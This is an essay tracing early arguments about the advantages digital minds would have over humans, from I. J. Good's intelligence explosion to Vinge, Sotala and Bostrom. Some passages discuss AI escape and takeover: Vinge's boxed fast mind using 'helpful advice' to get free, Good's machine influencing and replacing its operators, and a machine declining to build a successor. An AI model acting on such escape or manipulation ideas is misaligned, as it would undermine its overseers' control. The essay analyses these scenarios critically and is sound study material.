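# Early lists of the advantages digital minds would have over humans, from I. J. Good to Nick Bostrom

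## What counts as an advantage of a digital mind

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good began to write about what such a mind could do that a human could not. Over the next half century a few others wrote about the subject, including the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They argued that a digital mind could think faster than a person, and that its owner could copy it as easily as any other file. Engineers, or the mind itself, could inspect and change how it works, and a thousand copies with the same goals might work together without the quarrels that a thousand people would have. By 2012 writers were sorting these advantages into categories, and in 2014 Bostrom included a list of them in his book *Superintelligence*.

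The lists mix three kinds of entry. Some describe the machine itself (it runs fast), some describe what it could do as a result, and some describe what it might end up with, such as most of the money. The writers also seldom said whether they were comparing the machine with one person, a company, or everybody at once. Much of the disagreement about the lists comes from these two points.

### Digital minds and uploads

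Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) divides digital minds into two main types. Artificial general intelligences are systems that people design, and they need not resemble the human psyche at all. Uploads began as human minds and now run as programs.

The older usage of "digital mind" does not require that the program feel anything. Some writers now use the term more narrowly. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 experts, reserve it for computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. A program that out-thought every living physicist but felt nothing would be a digital mind only in the older sense. The early lists deal with what a mind can do, so the older sense fits them, and today's AI systems can serve as evidence about the lists before anyone settles whether those systems are conscious.

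Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe uploading as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They chose the word "emulation" because a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model that has learned from somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was gone.

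The early writers put designed AIs and uploads on one list, despite their different origins, because most of the supposed advantages come from the computer. A faster processor speeds up either kind of program, and either can be copied like any other file. Uploads also mattered to the argument because they offered a route to digital minds that needs no theory of thinking, so even someone who doubted that engineers would ever work out how to design a thinking machine had to address it. On Sandberg and Bostrom's account, the builders of an upload need the low-level facts about the brain and the rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, but they need not know why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. An upload's starting abilities are also known in advance, since it can do whatever the original person could do. Hanson could therefore ask what happens to an economy of copyable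 workers without first explaining intelligence.

Several of the listed advantages differ between designed AIs and uploads. Sotala notes that designers can build an AI to be easy to understand and modify, and that it might even read its own design documents, whereas an upload would inherit a brain that nobody fully understands. Estimates of the computing power they need also differ. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that running an upload in real time would most likely take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a second. For a designed AI, which may use any method that works, Sotala cites guesses of 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴.

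Designed AI has since advanced further than brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record the individual firings of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the number of neurons at about 140,000 in the adult fruit fly, for which whole-brain models exist, about 70 million in the mouse and about 86 billion in the human. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which announces a map of the complete male fruit fly brain, states that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". Present evidence about the lists therefore comes almost entirely from designed AI.

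### Serial speed and parallel capacity

Serial speed is how fast a system carries out steps when each depends on the result of the one before. Parallel capacity is how much the system can process at once. A long calculation in which every line uses the line above needs serial speed. Counting the votes in a thousand ballot boxes benefits from parallel capacity, because a thousand clerks can each take a box.

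Whether a brain or a processor is far ahead depends on what one counts. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces, Bostrom puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 firings a second and the rate of a modern processor at about two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. Suppose you recognise a friend's face in half a second. Each neuron can fire at most about a hundred times in that period, so your brain must have done it in a chain of no more than about a hundred steps. A processor gets through a billion steps in the same time. But your brain has 86 billion neurons that can work at once. If they all fired at their peak rate, which no real brain could do, they would fire some 17 trillion times a second in total, thousands of times the processor's count. This comparison is crude, since a firing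 and a clock cycle are different things, and today's chips also do many things in parallel.

The figure of 200 is rounded. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, measured an average maximum of 338 firings a second in 92 fast-firing human neurons, using slices of tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. That number lowers the ratio from ten million to about six million, which doesn't change the argument.

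Serial speed and parallel capacity are not fully interchangeable. Sotala illustrates this with a formula from the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. If a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, then *n* processors finish it 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as one. When nine-tenths of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it a little under ten times as fast as one, and even a million would not get past ten times, because the remaining tenth still has to run in order. Extra processors can instead handle a bigger problem, or the same one in finer detail. Sotala suggests that for a mind, this might feel like having a larger working memory, with more trains of thought running and more considerations in view at each decision.

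The ratio of ten million compares elementary steps, and nobody knows how many steps in a row a chip would need to do the work of one neural firing. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes a thousand and concludes that a digital mind could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster, given enough hardware. The advantage disappears only if each firing takes something like ten million steps in series. But this arithmetic shows how fast digital minds could think, and gives no reason to expect that the first ones, or the affordable ones, will run anywhere near that limit.

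There is some evidence that people also have a slow serial stage. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human senses take in about a billion bits a second while human behaviour puts out about ten. Other researchers dispute the output figure. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the serial stage of human cognition at tens of bits a second, and speech at about 39 bits a second in each of 17 languages. On either estimate, people take in far more than they put out, which fits the idea that they think deliberately about very little at a time. But these rates are in bits, not steps, so they don't show how much a faster clock would help.

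### From a property to an outcome

Sotala defines an advantage as any factor that may lead digital minds to gather more "optimization power" than humans, meaning an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, including through its allies and resources. This definition covers both how a machine works and how well it does in the world. Several steps connect the two, and each can fail separately, so it helps to distinguish a property of the machine, an ability that the property gives it, and an outcome that the ability brings about.

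Anyone with a digital mind's software and a spare computer can make an exact duplicate of it, a property later writers call duplicability. Shulman and Bostrom list it among the most basic features of software, limited only by available hardware. Human reproduction, in Sotala's account, takes nine months of gestation and then two or three decades before the child can do productive work. Nobody seriously disputes that digital minds have this property, and AI companies rely on it whenever they run one model for many customers at once.

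Copies of a digital mind can do the work of many people, but estimates of how many vary widely. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a calculation from 2025, starts from an estimate that OpenAI's model GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a person thinks about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to some 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI would have the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. On that basis the total falls to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a middle estimate of 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. A third method, which divides the company's hardware by the estimated computing power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000. The calculations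 all concern the same property but measure a day's work differently. They also cover only tasks the model can already do. If one copy cannot solve a problem, the others may well fail in much the same way.

More recent figures measure use directly but have the same difficulty. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 the heaviest one percent of the company's own users of its coding agent were regularly getting more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that this number adds up how long the agents ran and doesn't measure how much they got done compared with a person. It therefore doesn't show that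 the agents did the work of three extra researchers for each one on the payroll.

The outcome might be money, which depends on many things besides the copies. Someone has to want the work, and if a company owns the copies, it also owns the proceeds. Copies also compete with one another. Hanson expected owners to keep making them until each copy's wage barely covered its hardware, so that the copies would be rich as a group but individually poor. Sotala adds that whether the group could use its wealth would depend on whether the copies co-operated. He thinks copying could even be a disadvantage for uploads, who might get along no better than people do. This is the clearest reason to keep the levels separate, since the same property can lead to opposite outcomes depending on other facts. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* uses the term "conversion gap" for a present-day version of the problem,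 in which people, firms and countries differ in how well they turn advanced AI into useful work and economic gains.

Most entries on the early lists are properties. The abilities and outcomes that result from them appear in the explanation or are left for the reader to infer. Bostrom's 2014 book also lists six "superpowers", which are defined by tasks such as hacking and persuasion rather than by properties.

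### Better than whom?

Whether seven million digital workers is a large number depends on the comparison. It is more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million people. Epoch AI points out that it is also only about a hundredth of the world's working population. But it is roughly 700 times the staff of the leading AI laboratories, which Epoch AI puts at very roughly 10,000 people.

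Many of the standard comparisons measure a digital mind against one unaided person, such as those between neurons and transistors or between nine months of pregnancy and a file transfer. The machine wins these comparisons most easily, but they are the least informative about power, because people rarely act alone. An organisation already has many of the advantages on these lists. It can work on many things at once and keep working after any one member goes home. In a 2010 paper that Sotala discusses, Bach argued from this that corporations, governments and churches are themselves intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that advanced AI would make them stronger without changing the kind of thing they are.

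Sotala answers that organisations can add people to do more work in parallel, but cannot make their people think faster or redesign their minds. As organisations grow, they also become less efficient, and small interest groups inside them can capture their goals. The point about speed seems right. The points about efficiency and capture matter only if the copies really share their goals, which Sotala doubts in the case of uploads. Since the 2012 exchange, the two sides of the comparison have also begun to overlap, because organisations such as OpenAI now use AI agents alongside their human researchers.

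The writers' gravest worry compares digital minds with humanity as a whole. Sotala is concerned that digital minds with goals very unlike ours might together come to have more optimization power than the human race. It takes a long argument to get from "faster than a person" to that conclusion, because humanity has billions of members and everything they have built. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers a shorter argument. Small advantages in technology and planning have often let one human group dominate another, as with the Spanish conquistadors, so strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough. The conquistadors are a weaker example than they seem, because smallpox and large Native armies fighting on the Spanish side contributed much to the conquest, and neither was a matter of thinking better.

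### The writers from 1959 to 2014

Fairly few texts cover the subject from Good to Bostrom, and the later ones draw heavily on the earlier ones. Sotala's paper alone cites Vinge, Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who wrote in 2010 about how copied minds might co-operate. Hanson and Shulman explored the consequences of copying in depth, as Yudkowsky did in 1996 with the idea of fast researchers building faster computers. Other texts were lists of advantages. The Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, listed ten in 2002, and two more lists followed in 2012, one by Sotala with four categories and a shorter one by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Bostrom's 2014 book is a natural end point because it sorts the same material in two ways, as a list of properties and as a list of tasks.

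Good and Vinge, who come first, wrote essays. They mentioned advantages of digital minds in passing while arguing about other things, and neither numbered them.

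## I. J. Good, 1959 to 1965: speed, reliability and machines that design machines

In December 1958 Good, who then worked for the Royal Naval Scientific Service, gave a lecture at an IBM research laboratory in New York State. IBM printed it the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the lecture concerns the perceptron, an early artificial neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, and Good discusses the advantages of machines only in the last two pages. A longer paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963 and is mostly about a theory of how the brain stores and recalls meaning.

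### Fast parts, reliable parts and deliberate design

In the lecture, Good tried to guess how long an artificial brain would take to develop. He thought the size of the human cortex, with some five billion neurons, made an early date less likely. But he also thought that within ten years electronic parts might be more reliable than neurons and perhaps a million times as fast, as well as small and cheap. He assumed that a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second per operation, and in 1965 he expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980. These round numbers give the factor of a million. Processors reached a billion pulses a second around 2000. Bostrom's later ratio of ten million assumes a neuron five times slower and a chip twice as fast.

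Reliability is a separate advantage. Neurons are unreliable, and some die long before the person does. The brain copes by storing the same information several times over. A machine made of reliable parts could skip the duplicates, so Good thought it might need far fewer operations a second than a brain to do the same thinking. But engineers now run large neural networks in deliberately imprecise arithmetic, because the networks tolerate small errors and imprecise arithmetic takes less computing power.

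The remaining advantage Good described in the lecture belonged at first to the people building the machines. He called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind", whereas people can guide artificial selection intelligently. They can also study their own conscious reasoning by introspection, a help that a chemist trying to create life does not have. Good admitted that evolution had the advantage of working for a very long time over a very wide area. Once a machine is the designer, the machine has the builders' advantage, and the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on that.

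He also came close to the idea of duplicability. He favoured networks that start with partly random wiring, and he remarked that pseudo-random wiring, generated by a fixed rule, would ensure that every machine began in the same state. Programmers still start neural networks from pseudo-random numbers, partly so that they can repeat a run exactly. But machines that only start out identical would each have to learn everything separately. Copying a machine after it has learned saves far more work, and Hanson later built his argument on that.

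### Why speed would not be enough

Good did not expect a fast conventional computer to match a brain. He concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at the same time. His figures support this, although he did not write out the calculation. A processor a million times as fast as a neuron could at best do the work of a million neurons by handling them in turn, so five billion neurons would need 5,000 such processors. Each neuron also has thousands of synapses, the junctions through which it receives signals, and if the processors must handle each synapse separately, the number needed rises into the millions.

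Good reached the same conclusion by considering memory. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, or about one every two and a half waking minutes for seventy years. At a hundred characters each, they would fill a gigabyte. Good thought that computers of the early 1960s could already store that much, but could not find the right statement at the right moment, as people do without effort. To recall one fact we usually need several others in mind, so the links between facts matter as much as the facts. If people can word each idea in a hundred ways, a memory that stored wordings would need 10,000 links for each pair of associated ideas, while a memory that stored meanings would need one. Good inferred that the machine would have to work with meanings, and that only a highly parallel machine could search them quickly enough.

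Good thought it "just possible" that a less parallel design would be enough, since a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations than a brain performs. He still assumed a parallel design, because a computer that uses only a few of its components at any moment wastes the rest.

Whatever the machine's design, Good thought it would have to be fluent in ordinary language, so that an instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the instructor rapidly. He also suspected that something like natural language, as opposed to formal logic, is an essential ingredient of scientific imagination.

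Today's AI systems are much like the machine Good described. He assumed a very large artificial neural network that would learn by reinforcement and have access to an ordinary computer and a large store of information. A current language model is a very large neural network, and it can run programs and search the web. Its hardware is also highly parallel. Processor clock rates have risen little since the mid-2000s, and chipmakers have focused mostly on doing more at once. Good also suggested that artificial neurons could signal one another through tiny radio sets tuned to the same frequency, but today's chips have nothing similar. He was right that designers would not have to solve the philosophical problems of meaning before building such a machine. He believed that a network might in effect learn meanings from reward and punishment, much as a child does.

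Machines have not learned the way Good expected, however. Language models acquire most of what they know by predicting the next word across trillions of words of text, and reinforcement comes afterwards. At ten words per statement, a trillion words is ten thousand times what Good thought a person could learn in a lifetime. So machines have much more storage than he predicted, but they need far more teaching than a child does. Language has sped up instruction mainly after training, when a user can give a model a task in one sentence.

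### The intelligence explosion, step by step

The argument that made the 1965 paper famous takes up one paragraph. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". The design of machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The full argument needs more steps than he wrote down:

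1. An ultraintelligent machine exists. By definition, it far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is a better designer than any person.
3. People designed this machine. A better designer than they are can therefore design something better than it.
4. The new machine is a better designer in its turn, so it can also improve on itself, and so can each machine after it.
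5. Each machine actually builds the successor that it is able to build.
6. The improvements add up to an intelligence far beyond the human level.

Good stated the first two steps and went almost straight to the conclusion. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the third and later steps in *The Singularity* (2010). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that the repetition in step 4 is only implicit in Good. People now call the process recursive self-improvement, meaning that a system's improvements to itself make it better at finding further improvements. Chalmers separates it from the speed explosion, in which machine researchers speed up their own hardware, which shortens each new round of research. Either could happen without the other.

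Good considered an objection to step 5. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment until it was unrecognizable. This answers the worry about jobs, but a machine might have other reasons to hold back, or people might stop it. Chalmers thinks that a lack of motivation, or active prevention, is the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

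Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before that condition. In the 1959 lecture Good had already written that the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he had decided that an off switch would not be much protection. In a passage reproduced in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog 2012), he imagined the machine recommending its own operators, advising that they be well paid, and eventually replacing them with robots. The machine's advantage there is skill at influencing people, which has little to do with fast or reliable parts.

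Good's 1959 lecture already contains the idea of the technological singularity, and even the word "explosion", though History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates it to 1965. In the lecture, the first good machine costs $100 million and starts designing a better one.

### Critical size, and twice the price

In the lecture, Good guessed that a mechanical brain would not be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having many exceedingly good ones. He therefore considered work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

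The term suggests a nuclear chain reaction, which sustains itself only when each splitting atom sets off at least one more on average. The mathematician John von Neumann had used it in lectures in 1949, which lukeprog also quotes. Von Neumann thought that a machine below a critical size can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above that size can build more complex machines, and the process can become explosive.

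*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the idea a modern form. A small gain in research ability now produces a gain *R* times as large one round of development later, so gains grow if *R* is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. Even with *R* above 1, growth may not continue forever, because research problems get harder as the easy ones run out. The pace is also limited by *τ*, the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. When research runs very fast, the growth rate of a small gain approaches ln *R* / *τ*. With *R* at 2 and a delay of six months, a gain can double no faster than every six months, however quickly the researchers think. Good's very short transition therefore requires a short delay as well as an *R* above 1.

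Good's guess about usefulness was wrong. AI systems have been useful for years without setting off an intelligence explosion, so the transition has been longer than he feared.

Good made a different guess in his 1965 paper, in response to B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary intelligence would not be worth building. But if anyone could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent.

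Good gave no calculation for the figure of two, but Chalmers offers a reason why something like it might be true. A method that reaches human level is unlikely to stop exactly there if it is what Chalmers calls extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He expects machine learning to be extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Good's guess therefore fits designed AI much better than it fits uploads.

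Even for designed AI, a single doubling looks like too little. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), a philosopher's critique of the explosion argument, collects evidence on how much extra computing power improves performance. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that paper cites a finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If that pattern holds, each doubling adds about the same improvement, so a machine at twice the price would be only somewhat better than a person. Many doublings can add up to a large lead, as in chess, where programs passed the world champion in 1997 and are now far better than any human player.

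Good compared the cost of an ultraintelligent machine with its value. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good used that figure as a unit, the keynes. He suggested that the machine might be worth a megakeynes, or a million times as much, since it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He added that the value might be negative, because the machine might also make the human race redundant. Simulating ten billion neurons at $10 each would cost $100 billion, and he doubted that anyone would put up more than a millikeynes, which is £100 million, or about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time. That would pay for fewer than three neurons in every thousand.

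### Does a better mind design proportionately better minds?

Steps 3 and 4 of the argument show that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much, and without that the conclusion does not follow. Chalmers gives an example of diminishing returns in which the first machine improves on its makers by 10 percent, the next improves on it by 5 percent, the one after by 2.5 percent, and so on. The sequence never ends, yet no machine is more than about 21 percent better than the original designers. If every generation gained 10 percent instead, the forty-ninth would be a hundred times better.

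Good's argument needs something like the second pattern. Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It could fail because intelligence has an upper limit close to the human level, because returns diminish, or because greater intelligence does not always bring greater skill at design.

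Chalmers defends the thesis by arguing that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop right at the limit of possible intelligence. Small differences in ability also seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers also shows that a weaker version of the thesis is enough for the argument. It need hold only for one class of systems and for enough generations to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. It could also concern programming ability instead of general intelligence, if better programmers can create still better programmers and if programming ability goes along with other abilities that matter, such as the ability to do science.

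The Turing example is weaker than it looks because the basic idea of a general-purpose computer was still undiscovered when Turing worked, and a second Turing born fifty years later could not have discovered it again. Thorstad makes the general point by comparing research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first and later ones take longer. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by putting in far more people and money.

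This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, and it makes the proportionality thesis doubtful as a general law. It does not refute Good, because his argument assumes that the researchers themselves improve, and chip designers' abilities did not increase eighteenfold. The outcome depends on whether research ability grows faster than the problems get harder. Yudkowsky later restated Good's paragraph in similar terms, asking how much further improvement a mind gets from using its abilities to improve itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds another condition. If research needs both thought and experiments on scarce computers, and neither can replace the other, then additional thinkers will have to wait for computers and the process will fizzle out. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that people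 in the field remain divided on whether such an explosion is possible.

### Building an equal

In his doubling guess, Good assumed that human-level AI is most of the way to ultraintelligence. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) points out that even if people could, given enough time, create an AI that is their equal, and that AI could create another at the same level, it doesn't logically follow that either people or the AI could achieve unlimited improvement. In von Neumann's terms, a mind that can build only its equal is exactly at the critical size.

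Hall uses "universality" for the level, if there is one, at which a learning system can improve itself without limit. The evidence was against such a level existing. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimp-level AI. Two programs of the 1970s and 1980s, AM and Eurisko, came closest to open-ended learning but then stalled. A learner also needs some built-in bias towards certain kinds of pattern, and the bias that makes it quick in one area limits it in others.

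Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing case for universality. Individual scientists have limited memories, get set in their ways and die, but science as a whole replaces its theories when they fail and shows no obvious ceiling. If engineers can build one human-level mind, they can build a community of them, so Hall concludes that universality is possible. He thinks the average individual may fall just short of it. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially.

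If Hall is right, an explosion is still possible, but it would start later and more slowly than Good supposed, because it would need a whole community of machines as capable as research scientists. Hall also expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. That part of his case for a slow start has not held up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that AI systems already help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

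### The forecast

In the lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop, if anyone managed it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. That gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No machine built by 2000 came near his definition, which requires superiority to humans in every intellectual activity.

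Chalmers thinks software has been the main obstacle, so hardware trends are a poor guide to dates. Good's case suggests that hardware mattered too. He thought the machine would probably be a neural network, which would have to be enormous and highly parallel, and computers of that kind were not cheap enough until the following century. The missed date suggests that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but it does not affect the explosion argument, which begins only once that machine exists. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed that people found an association to deal with its dangers.

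## Vernor Vinge, 1993: thinking faster and thinking better

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is the text of a talk for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored that March. Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion and added that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge called the event the Singularity, the point where our old models of the world stop working because minds greater than ours are driving progress. Most of the essay is about whether people could prevent this or survive it. Vinge distinguished thinking faster from thinking better in a parenthesis, within an argument about locking up machines.

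### A million to one

The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought this would fail. He compared such a machine to a person shut in a house with limited access to outside data, whose masters think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the person's own time, he argued, that person could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

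Vinge called this kind of mind "weak superhumanity". It is equivalent to a human mind and has the advantage only because it runs faster. Running a million times faster than a human, it would get through a year of thought in 32 seconds and about 19,000 years of thought in a week. Even at the 10,000-fold speedup proposed in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, a week would give it about 190 years.

The escape is less certain than these numbers make it seem. The prisoner has plenty of time to think, but it learns about its masters only at their speed. If a master takes a minute to answer a question, the prisoner waits almost two years for the reply. It can compose each message with great care, but it gets no more replies in a day than a prisoner thinking at human speed would. Experiments would be slow for it too, since a chemical reaction that takes a day would last 2,700 years in its time. Speed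 therefore helps most in subjects such as mathematics, where progress can come from thought alone.

Vinge also guessed that the fast mind would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own time. In a separate passage on immortality, he wrote that a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person after a few thousand years. At a million times human speed, three thousand years pass in 26 hours, so on that view a sped-up human mind that could not grow might run out of new thoughts by the second day.

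### The dog mind

Vinge wrote that "strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-level mind running faster. He admitted that it is hard to describe precisely, so he offered a comparison. If a dog's mind were sped up enormously and lived through a thousand years, would it ever arrive at a human idea? Vinge clearly expected the answer to be no.

The core of the argument is sound. If a mind would solve a problem in time *T*, the same mind running *k* times as fast solves it in time *T*/*k*. The faster mind can therefore finish more before a deadline, but it still can't solve a problem that it would never have solved at its original speed. If superintelligence is only human thought on fast hardware, it will fail wherever human thought would fail even with unlimited time.

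The argument does not show that anything could stand above us as we stand above dogs. That would require problems that a better mind could solve and people could not, however long they had. People may also differ from dogs in a relevant way, because a person with enough time and paper can follow any explicit procedure, including any computer program, and a dog cannot. Still, someone who worked through a superhuman program by hand would get the right answers but might not understand any of them.

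Vinge's dog is also alone, and a solitary human would probably not arrive at calculus in a thousand years either. People of 19,000 years ago had much the same brains as ours, and it took hundreds of generations of talking, teaching and writing to get from their knowledge to ours. Some of what looks like a better mind is therefore accumulated knowledge.

In the original essay, Vinge added that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it fast, "we might see something different". Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, omits this. The remark deserved to stay, because it connects the two kinds of superhumanity. Speed alone doesn't make the dog smarter because its design is fixed, but software can be edited. A human-equivalent mind with 19,000 years a week could spend some of them studying and redesigning itself, so weak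 superhumanity might lead to the strong kind.

Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence seemed to rest on the weak model, and he thought the strong model would give better guesses about the future. The same complaint applies to much later writing. Speed can be compared by dividing a processor's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate, but there is no unit for the quality of thought. Bostrom gave quality its own heading in 2014, alongside speed and collective superintelligence.

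### Minds that merge and divide

At the end of the essay, Vinge describes strong superhumanity mostly in terms of communication. Strongly superhuman minds could exchange information at variable rates, some far faster than speech or writing. Pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem.

These features belong together because the rate of communication partly determines where one mind ends and the next begins. Two people who talk exchange a few dozen bits a second, so each knows only a little of what the other is thinking. If they could exchange memories and half-formed ideas as fast as the parts of one brain do, it would be hard to say why they still counted as two minds. Vinge suggested that there might be rules for distinguishing self from others based on the bandwidth of the connection. In a short essay attached to a later reply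 to his critics, he imagined a network in which very large minds form to work on a complex problem and then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size, for other jobs.

Vinge argued only that such minds would be very different from people, not that they would think better. Part of the missing argument is that a team of experts loses a great deal when each has to put what they know into words, and a merged mind would lose less. But merging would not obviously produce an idea that none of the parts could have had, which is what the dog comparison was about. Software can be copied, merged and resized whether or not it is clever.

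Today's AI systems have some of these advantages. Engineers can average the internal parameters of two models that started from the same original, and the result often keeps some of the skills of both. An AI agent can start a dozen helpers for a large task and stop them afterwards. However, the helpers still communicate mostly in text, the narrow channel that Vinge expected such minds to stop relying on.

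### Four routes and a date

Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence could arrive in several ways, and he took this as a further reason for confidence that it would:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
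- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first route leads directly to a digital mind. Vinge called the networks and the human-computer links Intelligence Amplification. He thought this was very likely much easier than building an AI from nothing, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. Even in 1993, he wrote, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought that computer systems at the time would break down under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups where administrators helped one another.

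The later lists dropped these routes because they compare digital minds with humans, and a person at a workstation is neither. The omission matters because the rival an AI has to beat is usually a person with a computer. Chess is an example of how that competition can change. Vinge proposed that tournaments admit teams of humans and computers. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint with his 2003 notes, adds that the former world champion Garry Kasparov had since developed the idea. Chess programs have improved so much since then that a human partner now adds little to them.

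Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove safer than building AI, but he was not sure it would. He wrote that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", and that millions of years of evolution have made competition between humans deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within thirty years. He based the forecast on the trend in computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another suspected single neurons do far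 more than people generally believe, which could leave computers ten billion times too weak. Vinge expected the software to take longer than the hardware. In 2003 he still found that range of dates reasonable, and it has four years left. AI systems now beat the best specialists to some famous proofs, but Vinge meant minds greater than ours in general.

### The symposium of 1998

Hanson collected responses to the idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Good was invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to each commenter, and two weeks of open discussion followed on a mailing list.

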